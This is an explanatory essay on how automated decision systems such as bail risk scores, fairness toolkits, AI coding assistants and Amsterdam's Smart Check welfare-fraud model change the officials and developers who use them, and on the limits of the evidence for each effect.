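# How automated decision systems change the people who build and use them, and what government oversight must account for

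## The claim that tools change the people who make and use them

An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or informs a decision about a person or a case. Some apply fixed rules, while others use machine learning, in which a program derives rules from past records. Governments use these systems to help decide who waits for trial in jail, which reports of child abuse need a visit and which welfare claims to investigate. In many of these settings, an official still makes the decision, and the software supplies a number or a recommendation.

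For example, a judge at a bail hearing has a few minutes, a charge sheet, a criminal record and a lawyer on each side. The file also includes a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6, which a statistical model computed from the defendant's age, past convictions and missed court dates. A high score means that similar defendants often missed court or were arrested again after release. The judge may follow the score or ignore it. The usual view is that the score adds information without changing how much risk the judge considers tolerable.

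A line of argument from the philosophy of technology disputes that last part. Applied to government, it runs as follows:

1. Designing a tool requires choices among values. Somebody decided that the score should predict missed court dates and arrests, and that it should leave out what a month in jail does to a defendant's job and children.
2. Working with the tool changes what people notice, believe, weigh, do or are able to do.
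3. The changed people then tune the tool, judge how well it works and decide what replaces it.
4. Oversight that relies on those people's judgement therefore uses a standard that the tool has already moved.

The last step makes the argument matter for government, because laws that require a person to review automated decisions rely on that judgement. But any step can fail. A tool may embody contestable choices without changing anyone who uses it. It may also change its users without affecting how they assess it. The third premise fails when the people who buy and tune a system never work with its output, which is common when a state office chooses the score and county judges read it. A change in someone's standard can also be an improvement. A score that makes a careless judge look at the record of missed court dates has changed the judge's standard, probably for the better.

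Automated decision systems can change two groups of people. Developers are the people who specify, build, tune or evaluate a system, including agency staff and contractors. Operators are the officials who work with its output. Feedback to users means any change that working with the system causes in either group's attention, beliefs, weighing of aims, conduct or skill.

### Discretion and automation bias

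Operators can change a policy only because the rules leave them discretion, the range of lawful decisions open to an official in a given case. Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, gave the standard account of discretion in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face, with too many cases, too little time, and rules that conflict or don't cover the situation. They cope by developing routines, such as rules of thumb about who deserves a closer look. Lipsky concluded that these routines, added up over all the cases, are the policy the public actually gets.

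A risk score gives an overloaded official a ready-made routine. If it shifts each decision slightly, the shifts add up over thousands of cases to a policy change that no legislature voted for. Lipsky's account also complicates claims about a tool's effects, since officials had their own habits and prejudices before they used any software. A claim about what a tool changed therefore needs a comparison with decisions that officials made on similar cases without it.

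The best-known way for the arrangement to go wrong is automation bias, which means following a system's output when other available information shows it is wrong. Psychologists who studied pilots and cockpit aids brought the term into use in the 1990s. They distinguished errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. The judge makes an error of commission by detaining a defendant based on a score of 5 when the file shows that the missed court dates belong to someone else with the same name.

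Feedback to users is a wider category than automation bias, which is an error in a particular decision and may disappear on the day the system goes offline. It also includes changes in how users think about their work. A judge could catch every wrong score and make no mistaken decisions, yet after five years of reading scores come to think of bail almost entirely as a question about risk.

### Five kinds of change and the evidence for each

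The second premise bundles together several changes that need different evidence.

| What changes | How it would look in the judge | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Reads the missed court dates first and skips the employer's letter | Records of what officials open, ask about and cite, with and without the score |
| Belief | Thinks young defendants are riskier than before | Officials' own risk estimates for the same cases, with and without the score |
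| Decision weight | Accepts less risk than before, at the same estimate of risk | Decisions compared at equal perceived risk |
| Conduct | Detains more people | Decisions on comparable cases, set against an unaided baseline |
| Skill | Sorts cases badly when the system is down | Accuracy of unaided decisions before adoption and after long use |

Conduct is the easiest of these to measure but the hardest to interpret, because a judge's decision depends on both the risk the judge estimates and how the judge weighs the two possible errors. Suppose the judge considers one new crime by a released defendant to be *w* times as bad as one needless detention, and puts the chance of such a crime at *p*. Detention then looks better when *p* × *w* is larger than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is larger than 1/(1 + *w*). If *w* is 4, the judge detains anyone whose risk is above 20 per cent. If *w* is 9, the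 threshold is 10 per cent.

Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk at 15 per cent. Without the score, and with *w* at 4, the judge releases him. With the score on file, the judge detains him. The score may have raised the judge's estimate to 25 per cent while *w* stayed at 4, or the estimate may have stayed at 15 per cent while *w* rose to 9. The court's records are identical in both cases. In the first, only the judge's belief has changed, and the new belief may well be more accurate. In the second, the judge has changed how much liberty counts against safety.

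Only that second change, a change in decision weight, is direct evidence of changed values, because the judge is weighing the same perceived facts differently. Perceived risk is the judge's own estimate after seeing everything, including the score. An experiment can record that estimate alongside the decision, as Ben Green and Yiling Chen did in their study of pretrial risk scores, but it can't be determined from court records alone.

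Even a measured rise in *w* may not show that a judge's values have changed. A post on the site of IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, discusses the philosopher David Morrow's argument that technologies are not always neutral because they change the drawbacks of certain options. A score does this by making release riskier for the judge, who has to explain ignoring a warning if a defendant with a 5 commits a crime after release. A judge who cares about liberty exactly as much as before may therefore detain more people. A proper test of values has to hold that personal risk steady too, for instance by keeping the score out of the public file.

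The third premise also requires the change in the judge to last at least until the judge sits on a committee to evaluate the score. If the judge's old pattern of decisions returns as soon as the score is removed, the tool influenced the decisions but did not lastingly change the judge.

### Changed people and changed data

Writers on algorithms also use the word "feedback" for a system's effect on its own data. In a hypothetical example, software forecasts drug offences in two districts where the true number of offences is the same. Last year patrols spent more time in the north, so the records list 60 offences there and 40 in the south. The software ranks the north first, the police chief sends most patrols there, and the next year's records show 75 and 25. A new version trained on those records ranks the north higher still. This is a data feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change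 the data on which it is later trained or judged, and it can run for years without changing how any officer thinks.

Feedback to users would change the officers themselves. After a year of using the map, an officer would take a young man standing on a corner in the north for a lookout, but in the south would assume he was waiting for a bus. The officer's suspicion and the skewed data call for different remedies. Sending some patrols out at random would help to correct the data, but the officer could remain suspicious even if the data were perfect. In practice each problem can worsen the other, since a suspicious officer makes more stops and those stops become records.

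The people a system sorts may change too. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) draw on the philosopher Ian Hacking's point that people who know how an institution has classified them may grow into the category or fight it, and officials may then adjust the category. Machine learning, they argue, replaces much of this open contest with feedback loops that the people inside them cannot see. They write mainly about the public, but they also observe that specialists are often mystified by how the systems they designed operate. In such cases, the developers in Premise 3, who tune the tool using their own altered judgment, may hardly understand what they are tuning.

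### Where the idea comes from

The best-known statement of the idea is "We shape our tools and thereafter they shape us." Many people credit it to Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist. A blog post, *We shape our tools and thereafter our tools shape us* (2013), instead traces it to an article about McLuhan in the *Saturday Review* of 18 March 1967 by his friend John Culkin, a Jesuit priest and professor of communication at Fordham University. According to the post, the line appears in none of McLuhan's published works, though the idea is entirely consistent with them. However, the Estate of Marshall McLuhan lists almost the same words under an anonymous voice on a 1967 record, *The Medium Is the Massage*. A page of collected notes, *We shape our buildings and afterwards our buildings shape us*, takes its title from an earlier version by Winston Churchill. None of these aphorisms includes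 a mechanism or an estimate of the effect's size.

Joseph Weizenbaum came closer to explaining how tools change people. In the 1960s, as a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation. According to the website Edge, many users became convinced that the program could feel empathy, and their reaction startled Weizenbaum into becoming a critic of his own field. *Computer power and human reason* (Weizenbaum, 1976) argues that a tool is also a symbol. People imagine it in settings it wasn't built for, which may change how they think about those settings. They then notice new problems and invent tools for them that nobody could have imagined earlier. A chapter published later, in *Computers, Tools, And Human Reason* (Weizenbaum, 1991), adds that people also learn from tools, because they build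 their picture of the world partly from them.

This is close to combining premises 2 and 3, with each leading back to the other. A court that has a score that predicts missed hearings begins to see bail as a forecasting problem, then wants a score for violence, and later one for sentencing. But Weizenbaum offered reflections without measuring this effect. The reactions to ELIZA show that users formed odd beliefs about a program, not that their values changed.

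Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) is the standard source for the first premise. Its most famous example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Winner says the planner Robert Moses had them built with as little as nine feet of clearance so that twelve-foot buses, and the poor and Black passengers who relied on them, could not reach his parks. Historians have since disputed the story, and even if true, it is poor support for a general claim because few designers are so deliberate.

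Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester is more useful. University of California researchers developed a machine that cut picking costs by roughly five to seven dollars a ton but cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. Winner reports that nobody accused the inventors of a plot, and that two scholars of the controversy found they had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Values shaped the machine through the researchers' choice of which problem to solve. Winner also observed that designers have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and that they soon lose most of it as people invest in the technology and form habits around it.

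Winner says less about the second premise, though one passage anticipates it. He wrote that in societies that depend on large technical systems, the need to keep the system running tends to crowd out other moral reasons. People answer appeals to justice or liberty by saying that this is "no way to run a railroad". He cited a study of American executives who had come to regard the corporation's chain of command as a model for politics. If managing such systems caused that view, it would be a change in decision weight. But Winner called the findings far from conclusive, and people who like hierarchy may be more likely to become executives.

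Don Ihde, an American philosopher, worked at a smaller scale, studying what happens when a person perceives the world through an instrument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* names him as the main representative of postphenomenology, an approach that treats technology as a mediator between people and the world. In Ihde's analysis, every instrument amplifies some of what a person perceives and reduces the rest. A blog post, *The Ethics of Technological Mediation*, repeats an example from the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek. A tree seen through an infrared camera loses most of its visible detail, while its heat pattern, a clue to its health, stands out. A risk score plausibly shifts attention in much the same way, toward a defendant's past arrests and away from an employer's letter.

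Verbeek extended this claim to morals in *The Technological Mediation of Morality*, which analysed ultrasound's role in abortion decisions and concluded that technologies help to form people as moral subjects. When a scan reveals a likely abnormality, expectant parents face a choice they would not otherwise have had. Engineers therefore share in the ethics of what follows, and *Materializing Morality* (Verbeek, 2006) describes them as doing "ethics by other means".

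Because this method begins from experience, it runs into difficulty when experiences differ. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller quotes Verbeek's claim that a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman, and compares it with two people's experiences. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role and felt as if he were carrying a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager made him feel like a superhero, and that he knew he would sooner or later pull the trigger. Judges may vary just as widely in how the score affects them, so an average effect could hide large changes in a few officials if most are unaffected.

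### The neutrality objection

Many engineers and members of the public believe that tools are neutral and only their users have values. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that few philosophers defend this view at length. Joseph Pitt is the clear exception. He defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, an endorsement that motivates action. By this definition, a bridge cannot have values because only people can endorse things. Pitt also argues that if an artifact contained values, we should be able to find them by examining it. A blueprint of Moses's overpass gives the clearance and the roadbed depth, but nothing in it marks the first as racism and the second as engineering. Pitt also asks whose values an object is supposed to contain when it means different things to different people. A university stadium, for example, may mean prestige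 to the president and a career to the players.

Miller replies that an artifact embodies a value when some physical feature of it is necessary for a value-laden function and has no other reasonable justification. Heyndels finds parts of Miller's case unconvincing but reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A purely physical description of an artifact leaves out what makes it an artifact, which is that people made it to do something. Investigators can establish what a thing is for, and from there which values it serves or harms. This reply is stronger for software than for bridges, because the developers of a risk score have to specify which outcome it predicts, somebody has to set the cut-off between "medium" and "high", and anyone with access to the documents can read both.

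Pitt's thesis also weakens the four-step argument less than it first appears to. He accepts premise 1, that people build things with ends in mind, and rejects the stronger claim that those ends then reside in the object. Premise 2 is a causal claim, and it can be true wherever values reside. The popular version of neutrality is a more serious challenge because it holds that using a tool leaves the user's values unchanged, which directly contradicts premise 2. Miller's broomstick gives that version some support, but only evidence about actual officials can settle the dispute.

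### The institutional objection

Social scientists object instead that technology itself explains little, and that what matters is the social or economic system around it. Winner states this objection fairly before answering it, and one of his own examples supports it. In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II put new moulding machines into his Chicago reaper works at a cost of about $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher price, and the company abandoned them after three years. By then they had served their real purpose, breaking the skilled workers' union. Anyone who wanted to understand what changed in that foundry would study McCormick and the union before the machines.

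The same reasoning applies to the judge. A county that fears headlines about released defendants will buy a cautious score and also pressure its judges in many other ways. If the judges become stricter, that pressure is the cause, and without the score the county would have found another way to apply it. This objection accepts premise 1, since interests plainly shape design, but denies premise 2 as a causal claim. It also weakens premise 3, because the people who renew the contract may answer to a budget office, whatever the judges have come to think.

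Winner granted that this view corrects a naive belief that machines remake society unaided. But he answered that, taken literally, it makes the features of technical objects irrelevant, and that the harvester shows they matter, since a cheaper machine suited to small farms would have changed the countryside differently. With risk scores, comparing courts can help separate the effect of the score from the effect of its setting. If courts with the same rules, leadership and caseload begin to diverge when only some of them receive a score, the score is having an effect. But differences between counties explain much of the result if judges using the same score become strict in one county and indifferent in the next. Farrell and Fourcade note that judges and police officers have also resisted algorithms as irrelevant, inefficient or a threat to their status, and a judge who never looks at the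 score is unlikely to learn much from it.

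## Fairness toolkits and coding assistants in developers' work

Premise 3 is more likely to hold for developers than for judges, because developers tune and evaluate systems for a living. Researchers have looked closely at two kinds of tools developers use in this work. Fairness toolkits check whether a model treats groups of people differently, and coding assistants write software on request.

### What a fairness toolkit calculates

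A fairness toolkit is a code library. The developer supplies a model's predictions and a label for each person's group, such as sex or age band, often along with the true outcomes. The toolkit returns fairness metrics, which measure how differently the model treats the groups. Most toolkits also offer corrections, which change the data the model learns from, the learning procedure or the finished predictions. IBM's AI Fairness 360 has more than 71 metrics and nine correction algorithms, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022).

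Suppose a model selects 50 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing the lower by the higher gives a ratio of 0.8. Under a common test from the 1978 US hiring guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths is a sign of possible discrimination, so this model just passes.

That 0.8 could come from a model that assigns free tutoring, where group B misses out on a benefit, or from one that orders fraud investigations, where group A carries more of a burden. The developer can't tell from the ratio which of these is happening, or whether the agency should be running the system at all.

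It can also hide a large difference in mistakes. Suppose the model selects people for fraud investigations, and that it catches everyone who committed fraud:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 100 | 100 |
| Selected for investigation | 50 | 40 |
| Committed fraud | 25 | 32 |
| Innocent | 75 | 68 |
| Innocent and selected | 25 | 8 |
| Share of innocent people selected | 33% | 12% |

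An innocent person in group A is nearly three times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B, and the model still passes the four-fifths test. A correction could raise the ratio to 1 by selecting 45 people from each group. But the list already includes everyone in group B who committed fraud, so the correction would add five innocent people from that group. Somebody has to decide which of these numbers matters, as Amsterdam's developers did when they built a model to detect welfare fraud.

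### The work that toolkits leave out

Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, examined what work toolkits present as ethics. They searched research papers and Google in mid-2021, found 57 candidates and kept 27, aiming for variety rather than a representative sample. Technology companies had produced 16 of the 27, which included checklists, card decks and worksheets as well as code. Each researcher read a third of the toolkits, looking for passages about values, users and other affected people, the work the toolkit requires, and the organisation where that work happens. The three then grouped the passages into themes.

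Wong and colleagues found that most toolkits present ethics as technical work for individual technical staff. Some describe fairness as "sociotechnical", meaning that it involves people and institutions as well as code, but most of their steps are for working on models. Many toolkits tell developers to consult affected people, but few explain how to find them or what they may decide. In the toolkits, outsiders give or receive information but have no power to change a design. One toolkit for governments recommends "power-aware" community engagement but gives no method for it. The researchers also found that the toolkits offer little help to a data scientist whose manager doesn't want to hear about a problem.

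The toolkits also borrow their standards. Audit-AI, which measures discrimination in data and predictions, takes its standard from the 1978 American hiring guidelines, and its documentation doesn't address whether those guidelines suit other countries or other kinds of decisions. One exception to the general pattern is the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which gives community groups questions to ask policymakers and vendors.

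Wong and colleagues suggest that toolkits may shape a developer's "professional vision", the anthropologist Charles Goodwin's term for the way a profession learns to see. A developer who learned about fairness from AI Fairness 360 might come to think of it as a property of a model's output, which a team measures and repairs before launch. That would be an example of premise 2. However, the evidence comes from documents, which support premise 1 better than premise 2. The toolkits contain choices about what counts as ethical work, but a developer can follow a manual and privately think it naive. Companies might also write technical toolkits because their engineers already see fairness as a technical matter. To test whether toolkits change developers' views or reflect them, somebody would have to give toolkits to some teams at random and compare how all the teams handle a new project months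 later.

Defenders of toolkits can reply that without them, teams would often do no fairness check at all. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which pressure to ship quickly discouraged practitioners from raising ethical concerns. In such a team, a worried engineer could bring a measured result, such as a ratio of 0.6, to a meeting. The documentation for Fairlearn, a toolkit that began at Microsoft, defines unfairness by its effect on people rather than by anyone's intentions, so developers who meant no harm still have a reason to check for it. This defense works best for harms that have a metric, since no ratio will show a developer that rejected claimants have nowhere to appeal.

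### How developers use toolkits

Deng and colleagues watched industry practitioners try to use fairness toolkits. All had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit. The researchers asked them to build a model to help teachers allocate tutoring, using data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools. Participants then spent about half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, chose one and tried to apply it, thinking aloud as they worked. Eleven people finished. The researchers also ran an online survey, in which 56 people completed at least one section.

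Practitioners wanted to learn about fairness from the toolkits and to get help explaining complicated results to non-technical colleagues, which gives the defenders some support. But some also misused the toolkits, largely because their organisations left little time for fairness work. As with Winner's foundry, the problem was partly due to the employer rather than the tool. An hour-long interview with a first-time user can show how people approach a toolkit, but not whether five years of using one would change what they consider unfair.

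Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, asked why practitioners adopt toolkits. They received 181 responses to their main survey and fitted a statistical model relating people's attitudes to their intentions and reported use. The two factors that stood out were the expectation that a toolkit would work, which predicted intention to use it, and habit, which predicted both intention and use.

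The habit result is relevant to the four-step argument because a developer who runs the same check on every project without thinking may stop asking whether it is the right check. But the survey measured only whether people used toolkits, and people who use a tool often are likely to report a habit of using it. The survey didn't measure whether developers' ideas of fairness had changed, so it is at most evidence about conduct.

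### Turning a policy aim into a prediction

Somebody has usually decided what a model will predict before a developer opens a fairness toolkit. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas call this step problem formulation. Their paper *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) draws on six months with a corporate data science team to describe how a team turns a broad aim into a target a model can predict. People negotiate the choice of target within the limits of the available data and methods, seldom with explicit ethical considerations in mind.

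Deng and colleagues set a tutoring exercise that shows how much can change in this step. The aim was to help teachers distribute tutoring more efficiently. The dataset contained grades, family background and other facts about pupils, so participants had to predict future school performance. But a pupil who will do badly won't necessarily benefit from tutoring. Suppose Ana will score 8 out of 20 with or without a tutor, while Rui will score 11 alone and 14 with one. A model that predicts grades puts Ana first, although tutoring would help Rui more. To predict the benefit of tutoring, the team would need records of similar pupils with and without tutors. A fairness toolkit can check whether the model ranks boys and girls evenly by predicted grades, but that check doesn't test whether grades are the right target.

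In government, people often disagree about the aim as well, and an accurate model doesn't resolve the disagreement. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries. They point out that a police force with a crime forecast could send officers where they will make the most arrests, or try to give a crime in a quiet district the same chance of a response as one in a busy district. It could also use the forecast to prevent crime or to respond faster to reports.

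Their interviews also show that clients shape the tools. A contractor who built a knife-crime risk score for gang members cut the variables from 18,000 to 200, then 20, then 8, so that the police could see how the score worked. He and the police had agreed beforehand on a target accuracy of about 75 per cent. An analyst at a tax agency found that clients lost faith in a model that left out their favourite warning signs, even before they looked at its results.

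This is an example of premise 1 in which the operators help design the system, and it complicates premise 2. If an inspector who distrusts cash businesses insists that the model include them, and the model then gives them high scores, he may take the scores as confirmation. His belief hasn't changed, but he may now hold it more firmly. To test for that, researchers would need to record his belief before the model was introduced. Veale and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so they could not compare beliefs before and after.

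### Coding assistants and code review

Researchers have better data on coding assistants because software companies record almost everything their programmers do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

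He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. To remove company-wide trends, they subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers' main, more cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

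Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before.

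These figures show changed conduct but not changed values, because a reviewer with twice the queue can care about bugs as much as ever and still click "approve". They are weaker evidence of cause than the output figures, since they are trends for one company without a comparison group. He and colleagues also found that pull requests the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the same author's other work in the same month, and drew slightly more comments. So reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI code more, but they had too much code of every kind. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, though that measure misses many defects.

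Evidence from open-source projects also shows why an unaided baseline matters. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that some very active contributors account for it. One group, which the paper calls fleet operators, already had poor review habits before agentic coding tools were in use, and these seem to have become worse. In early 2024 the group reviewed only about 50 per cent of pull requests, when the general rate was around 80, and its rate later fell below 30.

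### Coding assistants and skill

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 programmers did two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the full solution, and half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if AI made no difference. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

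The gap was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how the library fails. Finding errors is also the skill developers need most when checking code an assistant wrote. Laws that require a person to check automated decisions raise a similar worry about reviewers losing their skills.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who handed all the work to it averaged 39 per cent, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent, close to the group without AI. But participants chose their own approach, and curious people may both ask better questions and learn more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes more generally that such trials randomise the interface a person gets, not how the person thinks while using it.

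In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students either an AI agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students first built a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. The agent's users did this task better and faster, but then did much worse on questions about their own code. When both groups had to extend their games without the agent, its users did little better than the others, although they started from better code.

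Both trials show an effect on skill or understanding after a session of an hour or two. Neither shows experienced developers losing skills they already had; showing that would require following them for years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds differences between cohorts in records of how people practise, but according to the paper, its tests don't establish AI as the cause.

Surveys and interviews offer hints about longer use. Engineers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that when they use AI, they less often break a large problem into parts before writing code or step through code with a debugger. In 12 of 13 interview accounts in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), junior developers had come to take how-to questions to AI instead of senior colleagues, whom they still asked about design and business rules. Some of the juniors had set themselves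 rules, such as never using a function they didn't understand.

Other developers describe gaining skills. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 36.9 per cent described taking on work that had been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills. These are self-reports, and a developer who can finish a task with an assistant may not be able to do it alone. Still, a developer may understand each piece of code less well than before but be competent across a wider range of work.

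There is much less evidence about values. Students in the *(Im)Paired Programming* trial recognised that the agent left them with a weaker grasp of their code but still preferred it, which looks like a choice of speed over understanding. This preference probably didn't come from using the agent during the trial, because students who had used only the chatbot also favoured the agent for future tasks, rating it 3.9 out of 5 against 2.7 for the chatbot. It could have come from earlier experience, since the students had been coding with AI for 16 months on average.

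Developers can also keep a mistaken belief about a tool after using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which developers listed real tasks from projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. It increased their time by 19 per cent, yet afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may be out of date, but these developers were wrong about whether AI had helped them, despite their experience and having just used it on their own code.

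## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's welfare department worked from 2019 to 2023 on Smart Check, a model that scored benefit applications so that staff could investigate the suspicious ones. Its developers tested it for bias using methods much like those in a fairness toolkit, corrected what they found and tried the model on real applicants. A different bias then appeared, and the city cancelled the project.

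### What Smart Check was meant to replace

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare adviser to the city and former fraud investigator. He gave them to reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city's earlier methods were cruder, including home visits to every applicant until 2007 and a Fraud Scorecard that treated gender, education, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors.

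The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Officials also hoped to avoid another scandal like the childcare benefits affair, in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine-learning model that lets staff see how much each input raised or lowered a score. It used 15 inputs, including assets, past benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on to further investigation.

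The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so its examples were people officials had already chosen to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the benefit population. The city admitted that staff had to use their own judgement when applying that label.

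*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, describes three human steps after the model flagged an application. An enforcement employee checked whether the application needed investigating, a second employee investigated it, and someone in the income department made the final decision. The city also planned written instructions and training to prevent automation bias.

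### Choosing which errors to equalise

To test for bias, the developers had to decide what equal treatment meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated four common measures for the original model, before any correction:

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | What share of the group's flags were wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
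| False positive share | What share of the whole group did the model flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of those who needed no investigation, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that each group should bear the same burden of them. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on predictive efficiency. Statistical parity would have required the model to flag each group equally often, even if one group's applications contained more errors.

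The choice also ruled out equal false positive rates, which would have protected different people. A group's false positive share is its false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that needed no investigation. The figures above imply that about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. As long as these percentages differ, an imperfect model cannot equalise both measures. If the city had brought both groups' false positive shares to exactly 15 per cent, a Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would have had a 28 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 37 per cent for a non-Dutch applicant in the same position.

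Choosing between spreading the burden evenly over groups and giving every blameless applicant the same odds of being flagged is a policy decision that no calculation can settle. In Amsterdam, the welfare department made it. Members of the elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

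### The correction and the pilot

The team first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

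The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before adopting a model. This gave it a baseline for decisions made without the model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases labelled as needing no investigation, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model learned between wrongdoing and inputs that tended to go with a non-Western nationality. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

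The team corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model relied heavily on the number of past addresses, which is higher for migrants. After the correction, it relies more on past benefit claims, which are more common among parents. The table's first four rows each cover 100 applicants.

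| Applicants | Wrongly flagged before correction | Wrongly flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, no children | 8 | 8 |
| Dutch, with children | 12 | 20 |
| Non-Dutch, no children | 20 | 8 |
| Non-Dutch, with children | 20 | 20 |
| **All Dutch (200)** | 20 | 28 |
| **All non-Dutch (200)** | 40 | 28 |
| **All with children (200)** | 32 | 40 |
| **All without children (200)** | 28 | 16 |

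The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants is gone, and the model makes slightly fewer mistakes overall. But a team that checks only nationality would miss two problems. The model now wrongly flags parents two and a half times as often as other people, and the correction meant to help non-Dutch applicants has not helped those who are parents.

The live pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, about one in four, according to the city's final evaluation as reported by Çapkurt (2025) in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*. Staff then worked through a checklist of six questions. For one, they had to judge whether the three inputs that mattered most to the score clearly pointed to something unlawful, so they looked at the same evidence the model had used.

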